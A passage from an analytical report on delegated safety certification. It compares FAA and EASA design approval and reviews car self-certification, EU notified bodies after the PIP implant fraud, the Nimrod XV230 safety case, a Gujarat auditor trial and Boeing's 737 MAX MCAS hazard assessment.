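| Signatures on a finding made in the company | One, by a unit member | Two, by a designer and a verification engineer |
| Checking one's own design | The FAA permits it | EASA forbids it |
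| Authority's final review | Completeness and high-risk areas, usually without the technical basis | A sample of high-risk findings, with the technical basis |
| Reach of the audits | Delegated certification work | Design decisions as well |
| If the company loses its approval | The project can continue under FAA staff and individual designees | The company must stop design work |

Winkeler and colleagues prefer the European arrangement. They argue that a company that answers for every finding has a stronger sense of accountability than one that makes findings on the authority's behalf. They also point out that a European company checks all its compliance evidence, whereas an ODA unit checks only the part the FAA assigns to it. A European company may write procedures to suit its own organisation, while ODA members must follow the FAA's. Brazil has adopted a similar system, except that a Brazilian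 manufacturer can obtain a type certificate without organisational approval.

A second signature and an audit of design decisions give a European company more chances to catch a mistake, but they do not remove the conflict of interest, because both signatories work for the manufacturer. The European system also depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, much like the American one. EASA funds its checks more directly than the FAA, which pays for certification out of federal funds. EASA charges manufacturers fees that usually cover the full cost, and Airbus put its own fees at about €2 million a year for each certification project.

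### Disclosure duties and the 2020 Act in practice

In the 2020 Act, Congress tried to ensure that the FAA learns what designers know. The maker of an airliner must now give the agency safety-critical information about the design. This covers how automated systems such as autopilots work and fail, and any failure condition classed as hazardous or catastrophic. The manufacturer must also report if the aircraft would handle too poorly to meet the rules without software, and must disclose new information that emerges after certification. A company that fails to disclose faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the FAA may also fine an individual who knowingly makes a false statement on the company's behalf.

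A $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of redesigning an airliner. The duty may have more effect through the record it creates, because a company can no longer defend an omission by saying that nobody asked for the information. The Act also requires the FAA to assign advisers to the ODA units of large airliner and engine manufacturers, and bars the manufacturers and the agency from blocking contact between FAA staff and unit members.

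Several of these changes had reached the FAA's working rules by late 2026. The September 2022 policy on interference, FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members (UM)* (2022), also covered members' contact with the agency. The old main order, FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures, Including Change 3* (2013), remained in force until 30 March 2026, more than five years after the Act. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, a summary of the new order, it provides for FAA approval of unit members at companies that certify their own designs, assigns those members FAA advisers, protects them from interference and explicitly lets them talk to the FAA. In the draft, the FAA said the order would introduce a systems-based approach to oversight.

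Congress renewed some of the Act's provisions in *Public Law 118–63* (2024), which reauthorised the FAA and added a section on training unit members. The FAA has since told a House committee that this training is annual.

### Who stays responsible

A delegated finding counts as the FAA's, and the agency can reconsider and reverse it, either on its own initiative or after a petition from anyone affected. However, in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court case about the lavatory fire, Chief Justice Burger wrote that the manufacturer and the operator have the duty to make an aircraft conform to the rules, while the FAA is responsible for policing their compliance.

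The suits against the government failed because US law, which generally allows claims over the negligence of federal employees, makes an exception for decisions that involve policy discretion. The Court applied this exception to the FAA's choice to spot-check manufacturers, both in the Varig case and in a second case, over a small airliner that caught fire in 1968 because of a faulty cabin heater. The exception also covered inspectors' decisions about what to check under that policy.

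Under the ruling, if a delegate approves a dangerous part, victims can sue the manufacturer but will struggle to recover damages from the agency that chose to rely on it. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that the government's protection does not cover officials who ignore a specific mandatory rule. Each firm duty that Congress imposes, such as the review of human-factors assumptions before delegation, therefore removes some of the discretion that the government relied on for its defence in *Varig*.

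### The push for faster certification

By 2026 political priorities had shifted back towards faster certification. In June the FAA proposed to revise Part 25, the airliner design standard, and bring it closer to Europe's. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* that manufacturers often need an exemption from a rule, a special condition for a novel feature, or a finding that a different design is equally safe. The proposal would write the most common of these into the standard, for instance on emergency exit lighting and lavatory fire protection. The FAA expects lower costs and faster approvals, with safety at least as high as before. Where the agency has repeatedly made the same decision, a general rule should save work without much effect on which designs pass. The proposal does not address who makes the findings.

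On 30 September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for faster aircraft approvals and warned that the United States could fall behind China. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*, gives two examples of delay. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 7, a smaller MAX, in August after more than eight years, and the 777X is over five years behind its original schedule. These delays do not show how much time was spent on paperwork, and Shepardson (2026), in *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*, notes that Boeing ran into a series of issues with the MAX 7. Comments on the FAA's proposal closed on 24 September, and a week later the agency had not given a date for a final rule.

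Boeing has also regained some delegated power. In July the FAA said the company could resume certifying all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety* (2026). The decision covers airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft coming off the production line.

A bill in Congress, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, covers air taxis and other new kinds of aircraft. It would require the FAA to publish guidance that separates routine findings from "safety-critical" ones and sets criteria for the people who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA would also have to publish expected timelines, but a Senate committee amended the bill to make them non-binding before passing it on 22 July with three votes against, Inman and colleagues report. Published categories would let manufacturers plan ahead and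 show outsiders which findings the FAA had decided to keep. These categories would be hardest to define for the aircraft the bill covers. The FAA can call a finding on a seat cushion routine because it has seen thousands of them, but no electric air taxi had received a type certificate as of December 2025, according to the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee.

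## Other arrangements: carmakers' self-certification, paid outside certifiers and safety cases

Car seats in the United States must also pass a fire test. Under federal standard 302, a strip of seat material laid flat must not burn faster than 102 millimetres a minute. The carmaker satisfies itself that the material passes, without sign-off from an official, delegate or outside engineer, then certifies the whole car by fixing a label near the driver's door. European law requires makers of riskier medical devices to use an outside certifier, which they choose and pay. In Britain, operators of some dangerous equipment must write a full argument for its safety.

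### US cars: certification before testing

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the US vehicle standards but does not approve vehicles before companies build them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains. The vehicle-safety chapter of the U.S. Code (2023) requires manufacturers to certify their own vehicles with reasonable care and prohibits them from issuing a certificate they have reason to know is false or misleading.

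The company largely decides how to show that care. In a notice on vehicles with unusual designs, NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures in its standards govern the agency's own compliance tests, so a carmaker may rely on a simulation or a different test. The carmaker also does not have to design the car so that the agency can run the official test, which matters for vehicles without a steering wheel or driver's seat. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to set out its methods in a certification plan before it makes any findings.

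After manufacturers certify their vehicles and equipment, NHTSA's compliance office tests new ones at random, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*. The manufacturer must recall a car if it falls short of a standard, or if it meets every standard but has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The company must report such a defect within five working days of deciding that one exists, and it must offer the repair free.

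Self-certification suits an industry that sells millions of cars a year in hundreds of versions. New models don't have to wait for NHTSA's approval, and a carmaker cannot say that the government approved its design. The law also requires NHTSA to state its standards in objective terms, so that a manufacturer and a government laboratory can each test whether a car meets them.

The weakness of self-certification is that a certificate covers only hazards for which a standard exists, and NHTSA is slow to write standards. Of the 22 rules Congress ordered it to issue between 2012 and 2015, it had completed six by 2022, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. In late November it proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its standard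 for automatic emergency braking. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA said the technology had progressed less than expected, and that a road-safety group called the delay unnecessary.

Recalls are an imperfect safeguard. NHTSA researchers put the completion rate for recalls between 2010 and 2014 at 67 per cent, so about a third of the affected cars went unrepaired. Drivers can ignore a recall notice, whereas airlines may not fly an aircraft that is overdue for a mandatory repair. Recalls also depend on someone recognising the defect. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, and the Transportation Department's Inspector General has found problems in NHTSA's defect investigations.

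### Automated vehicles and the proposed safety case

US vehicle standards mostly describe hardware such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. None yet tests how well software handles the whole task of driving. A company can therefore certify a driverless car with conventional controls by showing that the hardware complies, and no official has to assess how well the car drives before it goes on sale.

Since 2025, federal policy has mainly removed obstacles to automated vehicles. The Transportation Department announced a framework for them in April 2025. In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions, which let companies deploy vehicles that do not meet a standard. In June, the department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

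Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that by July the administration was also working on requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. The planned rule appears in the federal regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA intends to identify the skills an automated driving system must have and devise "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests for them. The agency would first ask the public how to assess such systems, so a binding test will probably take some time. A driverless car that meets every standard for brakes and lamps can still obstruct police, fire engines and ambulances. The department has meanwhile urged developers to prevent this, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

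A repeatable test works well for seat foam because the strip burned in the laboratory is fairly representative of the foam in a car. Driving situations are harder to sample. A developer could train its software on the tested situations and learn little about how it performs in others. Some legislators therefore want manufacturers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

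The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a House bill, would prohibit the sale of an automated driving system unless its manufacturer has developed a safety case. The evidence would have to show that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury", according to wording quoted in The Trucker, a trade publication. The manufacturer would have to give the safety case to the Transportation Secretary "upon request". NHTSA could set requirements for safety cases by regulation, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Representative Gus Bilirakis has since offered a substitute for the whole text, so the details may change.

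Under the draft that a House committee discussed in January, manufacturers would certify their own safety cases. Smart Cities Dive also reported that the draft would bar states from regulating automated vehicles whose safety cases NHTSA had on file. In testimony to the committee, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could deploy vehicles commercially without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". He also warned that crash reporting would be less extensive than NHTSA already requires for highly automated vehicles.

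That objection is strong when it comes to deployment. A manufacturer could have put cars on the road before anyone outside the company had read its reasoning, and filing the safety case would also have shielded the manufacturer from state rules. The case would be more useful after deployment. It uses the same test of unreasonable risk that applies to safety defects, so investigators could compare what the company had argued with what its cars did.

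### European notified bodies

Under European product law, legislators set essential requirements and private standards bodies write the technical specifications, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. If a product meets the European standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements, and the manufacturer may apply the CE mark and sell it throughout the EU. Manufacturers of low-risk products apply the mark without any outside check, but those of riskier products first need a certificate from a notified body, so called because a member state has notified the European Commission that the body is competent.

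Most notified bodies are private companies. The manufacturer may choose any body authorised for its type of product, and pays its fees. This gives Europe specialist examiners without a central agency to employ them, and a certificate from one country is valid in all the others. But a demanding certifier may lose customers to a more lenient one.

Under the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, which was in force at the time of the breast implant fraud, a notified body could have three tasks for the riskiest devices. It audited the manufacturer's quality system, the set of procedures for design, production and inspection. It examined the design dossier, which described the product and how the company would make it. It also carried out surveillance to make sure that the company kept following the approved procedures. An auditor could do all this by reading documents, questioning staff and walking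 through the factory, without cutting open an implant.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold silicone breast implants around the world. To save money, it filled some of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its approved design. French criminal investigators dated the fraud to October 2002. By the time French inspectors uncovered it in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Health agencies advised many of them to have the implants removed because they risked rupturing early and the gel was an irritant. A woman could not find out which gel she had without an operation, because PIP had used the two gels unpredictably.

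PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It certified the design in March 2004, about 17 months into the fraud, and again in May 2009. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times and announced each visit in advance. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived.

Accounts differ on how well PIP hid its purchases. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that the company falsified invoices so that it appeared to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. French judges reached a different conclusion, set out in a 2023 ruling by the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*). They found that PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the computer records but did nothing to disguise how little approved gel it bought. In 2004 it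 bought no approved gel, yet made about 20,000 implants of the certified model. If the judges are right, an auditor could have discovered the problem by comparing purchases of approved gel with the number of implants made, or by asking the gel's only authorised supplier how much it had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was complicated because PIP bought many raw materials for several kinds of implant, held stocks from earlier years and sometimes cancelled orders. The certifier said it had no reason to work through this without some sign of trouble. It added that the reported rupture rate for PIP's implants was about 0.04 per cent from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers', and rose only at the end of 2009. The judges were not persuaded, partly because the auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps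 in an audit.

### What the courts required of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008. PIP went bankrupt, and she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected her claim because it held that certification existed to let products onto the market, not to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

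In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. The directive said only that these bodies "may" visit unannounced. The judges accepted that certifiers need some discretion but said it must have limits, because a certifier free to ignore evidence of a non-compliant device could not do its job. They therefore required notified bodies to be alert and, once there is evidence that a device may not comply, to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand.

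The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court's view, that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. However, it left the conditions for compensation to national law, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

Certifiers who have to act only when they have evidence of a problem have little reason to look for it. French courts partly addressed this problem by treating the missing gel purchases as evidence that competent auditors should have noticed in November 2004. In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld claims by 13,456 women and confirmed provisional awards of €3,000 each for anxiety, or about €40 million in all. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's press release, *Confirmation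 des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the missing purchases called for surprise inspections, which would necessarily have exposed the fraud.

The Cour de cassation confirmed in 2023 that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties, but it overturned the award. The appeal judges had held the certifier responsible for implants sold from April 2001. That was before the fraud began, and more than three years before the audit at which they said the certifier should have noticed the fraud. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to another court, in Lyon.

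### The Medical Device Regulation

The European Commission acted without waiting for the courts. In a 2013 recommendation, which Lexaris reproduces, it recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers, or their critical subcontractors or suppliers, without notice. The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive in May 2021, made unannounced audits a legal duty. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but a notified body must now make at least one unannounced audit every five years and must test samples from production or check that the manufacturing process matches the approved documents. It must also carry out a surveillance audit at least once a year.

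The stricter rules created a backlog because there were too few notified bodies to reassess every device, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines. Many high-risk devices may stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027, and most others until the end of 2028, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate in time and the device has not changed significantly. As of December 2026, some European patients still receive devices that a notified body last certified under the rules that applied to PIP. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, in part by abolishing the five-year limit on certificates. That would free examiners for other work but remove a fixed date by which a certifier has to review the whole file again.

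### How a safety case works

Car standards and notified bodies both rely on written requirements for what a product must do. Safety cases are meant for systems too complex or unusual for a fixed list of tests. Britain has required them for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, who knows the installation best, has to find the hazards and explain why its precautions are enough.

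A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. Authors often draw it as a tree using goal-structured notation. The main claim is at the top and branches into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, a calculation or a service record to support it. According to guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (2007), the evidence may be factual, historical or analytical, or may come from tests or judgment. The ministry also distinguished this body of evidence from the safety case report, which people review and sign.

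A safety case might claim that the risk of fire is tolerable in a bay of an aircraft's fuselage where fuel pipes run close to a hot-air duct. Three smaller claims could support this top claim: fuel does not leak into the bay, the duct is too cool to ignite it, and the crew can put out any fire that starts. The author would need leak records, temperature measurements and a test of the extinguisher. If the records show leaks, the first smaller claim fails and the top claim depends on the other two. The main attraction of the method is that a reader can see which parts of the argument depend on which evidence.

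### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a duct that ran at about 400 degrees. The fire was in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

All three claims in the example would have been false for this aircraft. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, the duct was easily hot enough to ignite the fuel, and nobody could fight a fire there. Engineers had introduced the flaws in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Military regulations of September 2002 required a safety case, which gave the aircraft's manufacturer and owner a reason to look for the flaws again.

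*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, describes how three organisations produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

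BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and the review found that it deliberately withheld how many hazards remained. The ministry's team signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ signed without reading any of them. The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as tolerable. In November 2004, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review considered a missed warning.

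According to the review, everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became paperwork to support a conclusion already reached. A second or third signature adds little protection when each signatory assumes the others have read the evidence.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazards and prevented the loss. BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, and Haddon-Cave could only rank the possible sources of fuel by likelihood. But he had no doubt about the duct's role, and the criticism of the safety case does not depend on how the fuel got there, because a hazard that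 could destroy the aircraft was on the list and nobody had assessed it properly.

### Haddon-Cave's case for "risk cases"

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a wider culture of "paper safety". Consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was right. The RAF engineers and crews who worked with the Nimrod played no part in its safety case, and few knew that one existed.

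Haddon-Cave was also wary of the tree diagrams. He had seen some that were yards long, and a large diagram can impress readers without being sound. An author who starts from the claim that a system is safe will also tend to look for evidence that supports it. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, recommended using "the risks are controlled" as the top claim instead. The author then has to list the risks and identify where more work is necessary.

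Some of these problems were known before BAE Systems finished its work. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, had heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote many of them and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them short and readable, and giving maintenance staff and crews a major role in writing them. He also wanted the armed services or their regulator to write them, not industry. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new military airworthiness authority independent of the teams that bought and supported aircraft (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, 2009).

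Moving the work in-house should make it better informed, since the people who fly and repair an aircraft know where it leaks. It is less clear that in-house staff would be more sceptical. The ministry's own team classified H73 as tolerable when its department was under heavy pressure to cut costs.

### Who pays the checker: a trial in Gujarat

PIP and Nimrod became famous because the checks failed, so they cannot show how often a checker paid by the company fails, or whether a different arrangement would do better. The best experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

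Gujarat requires plants that have a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's air and water emissions and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. With the regulator's help, researchers studied 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half to a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
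|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who checks the readings | Usually nobody | Independent engineers, who repeat a random sample |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineers repeat measurements at plants in both groups. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

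Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more truthfully at the plants under the new arrangement, so the change came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors.

Average emissions at plants in the new scheme also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That is a modest fall for a typical plant, but most of it came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. Honest reports were useful because officials could act on them by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity.

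The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Auditors may have become more honest because they no longer depended on the plant for next year's contract, because an engineer might repeat their readings, or because they earned more for accurate ones. A government that only moved fees into a central fund might not get the same result.

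Applying the findings to aircraft or other complex technology is harder still. An engineer can roughly check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but no quick test can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours. Checking most of a safety analysis means asking another expert to go through the reasoning, and the manufacturer may employ most of the people who know the system well enough to do so. Random assignment also works best when one auditor can easily replace another. In Gujarat, the auditors generally knew how to take a correct reading but had reasons not to report it. Better incentives might have persuaded QinetiQ's staff to read the Nimrod reports, but they would not have taught anyone to recognise a hazard that the reports left out.

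The trial's findings apply best to the parts of an assessment that an outsider can count or measure again, such as PIP's gel. A randomly assigned auditor who knew that someone might repeat the work would have had good reason to compare the gel purchases of 2004 with the 20,000 implants.

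## A delegated safety assessment step by step: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS was a chain of judgments, most of them made by Boeing's staff, about how the software might go wrong and what pilots would then do. No outsider could check it by repeating a measurement, as the engineers in Gujarat had done. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed everyone on board, 189 people on the first flight and 157 on the second, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

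Two safety agencies have examined the assessment using Boeing's documents and presentations. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) published *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), its final report on the Lion Air crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued a set of recommendations, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, in September 2019.

### What MCAS did and why Boeing added it

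An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further at high angles of attack. US rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, because a pilot might then pull too far without noticing.

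Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also move the stabiliser, using switches on the control wheel, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. This is called trimming. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser, which can counteract a badly set stabiliser up to a point.

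MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser back once the angle fell. Pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

KNKT found that Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would not need simulator training. This gave the company a reason to treat MCAS as a small addition. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, staff at an internal meeting in June 2013 were concerned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work, so they planned to describe it as part of the existing speed trim system.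 This described the software accurately, since MCAS ran as part of that system. But an FAA engineer deciding where to look first would probably pass over an extension of something already approved, when the engineer needed to find out what the extended system could do to the aircraft that the old one could not.

### The first hazard assessment

In late 2012, Boeing carried out a preliminary functional hazard assessment of MCAS. In this early step, a manufacturer assigns severity classes to possible failures. Boeing's pilots tested the failures in a motion simulator. In one, MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not have, by 0.6 degrees, the maximum then permitted. In another, it moved the stabiliser for three seconds.

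Boeing classified both failures as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions that airliners usually fly in. It rated unintended activation as hazardous in the wider operational envelope, where it had tested MCAS in a tightening turn. Because of the rating for normal flight, Boeing did not have to trace the consequences of each component's failure, or work backwards from a loss of control to the faults that could produce it. KNKT concluded that tracing those consequences could have exposed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

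The simulator tests also did not include a false angle-of-attack reading, the fault that later set off MCAS on both accident flights. Boeing's engineers instead moved the simulated stabiliser directly, so the pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn. A false reading would also have activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and brought up alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed.

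Boeing told the investigators that it wanted to test how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause. This is somewhat reasonable, because one test can then stand for many faults, but a real crew has to deal with the cause and the movement together. A reviewer could have asked what else the pilots would see, hear and feel at that moment, and could have had Boeing repeat the test with the sensor failing. The NTSB later recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany such a failure.

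### The assumption about pilots

The "major" classification depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise a stabiliser movement they had not commanded, could hold the nose up with the column without unusual skill or strength, and would then immediately trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, they would follow the runaway stabiliser emergency procedure, which they had to know by heart. Its main step was to turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches.

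These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing said it used them for all its models. The FAA's flight test guide allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to reduce heavy control forces. KNKT describes the expected response time as three seconds. FAA guidance on autopilot failures uses the same figure, requiring test pilots to wait at least that long after recognising a failure in cruise before they start to recover. This minimum test delay does not show how fast airline pilots respond to a surprise.

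A reviewer could have asked for evidence from ordinary airline crews, but Boeing would have had difficulty supplying it. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but the FAA still did not require manufacturers to use them. Boeing therefore made an assumption that the FAA allowed, and neither had tested it against the failure that occurred.

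Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. They decided that this was no worse than a single activation, because the pilots would trim out each movement before the next. This again assumed that pilots would respond as expected. If a crew trimmed too little each time, the errors would add up.

### One sensor

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight control computers, each of which received data from the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after the aircraft was powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. MCAS did not compare the two sensors' readings.

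Boeing had analysed sensor failures, but as part of the air data system, which supplies the airspeed and altitude displays. In that analysis, it considered the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other, and judged the effect hazardous until the crew recognised the problem. It calculated that this combination was extremely unlikely because it treated the two failures as independent. MCAS, however, needed only one false reading to activate wrongly. Someone who read either the air data analysis or the stabiliser analysis alone might have found nothing wrong. The assessment lacked a check across both analyses of which systems used the sensor and what they would all do when it was wrong.

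KNKT argues that a hazardous classification would have ruled out the single sensor, since a hazardous failure may happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. But Boeing reported 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about one in 10 million hours, close to the limit, although the count covers only events during or shortly after take-off. KNKT calculated a rate ten times higher from the single failure in the MAX fleet's first 500,000 hours, counting two sensors per aircraft, but one event is a weak basis for a rate.

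Based on the longer record, Boeing might have been able to justify a single sensor even under a hazardous classification, though it would have had to do the analysis first. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out a single sensor whatever its failure rate.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In March 2016, about a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing decided to change MCAS to improve the MAX's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The revised software could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times the original limit. The limit at high speed, where the same movement has more effect, was 0.65 degrees. MCAS could now make its largest movements in the first minutes of a flight, soon after the pilots retracted the flaps.

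According to Boeing's requirements document for MCAS, the company reassessed the hazards through simulator evaluations and engineering analysis, and the severity classes did not change. The table shows how Boeing dealt with each kind of failure.

| Failure | Original assessment | After the 2016 change |
|---|---|---|
| Full movement at high speed | Pilots flew it at 0.6 degrees; major | Boeing kept the earlier result |
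| Full movement at low speed | Outside the original design | Boeing rated it minor |
| Movement for three seconds | Pilots flew it; major | Engineering analysis, with no new low-speed test |
| Repeated movements | Staff discussed it but did not simulate it | Not simulated |
| False sensor reading with its alerts | Not simulated | Not simulated |

It is unclear whether Boeing's pilots ever experienced the full 2.5 degrees in these tests. One part of KNKT's report describes a low-speed simulator evaluation with a result rated minor. Another part says Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree limit and never let the stabiliser reach 2.5 degrees. The NTSB's account matches the first version. In both versions, Boeing left out the repeated movements and the alerts.

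The speed at which MCAS moved the stabiliser helps to explain how Boeing could quadruple the movement without changing the class. The normal rate was 0.27 degrees a second, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds. The original movement of 0.6 degrees took just over two seconds, so it would have ended before a pilot had to react. The new movement of 2.5 degrees took more than nine seconds. A pilot who started trimming after three seconds would face a movement of 0.81 degrees, not much more than before, but one who took ten seconds would face all 2.5.

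The change therefore made the assumption about pilots far more important, so it should have been tested again at that point. A reviewer who saw both numbers could have asked Boeing to show what would happen if a crew took ten seconds to react instead of three, and MCAS then activated again.

### Which findings the FAA delegated, and when

After the crashes, the Transportation Secretary created a special committee of aviation experts to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) describes how the FAA divided the work of certifying the MAX with Boeing. Boeing applied for an amended type certificate in January 2012. The FAA initially delegated 35 of the project's 93 certification plans to Boeing's ODA unit and kept the other 58. That division changed over the next five years as the FAA grew more confident in the design and in Boeing's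 ability to manage the work.

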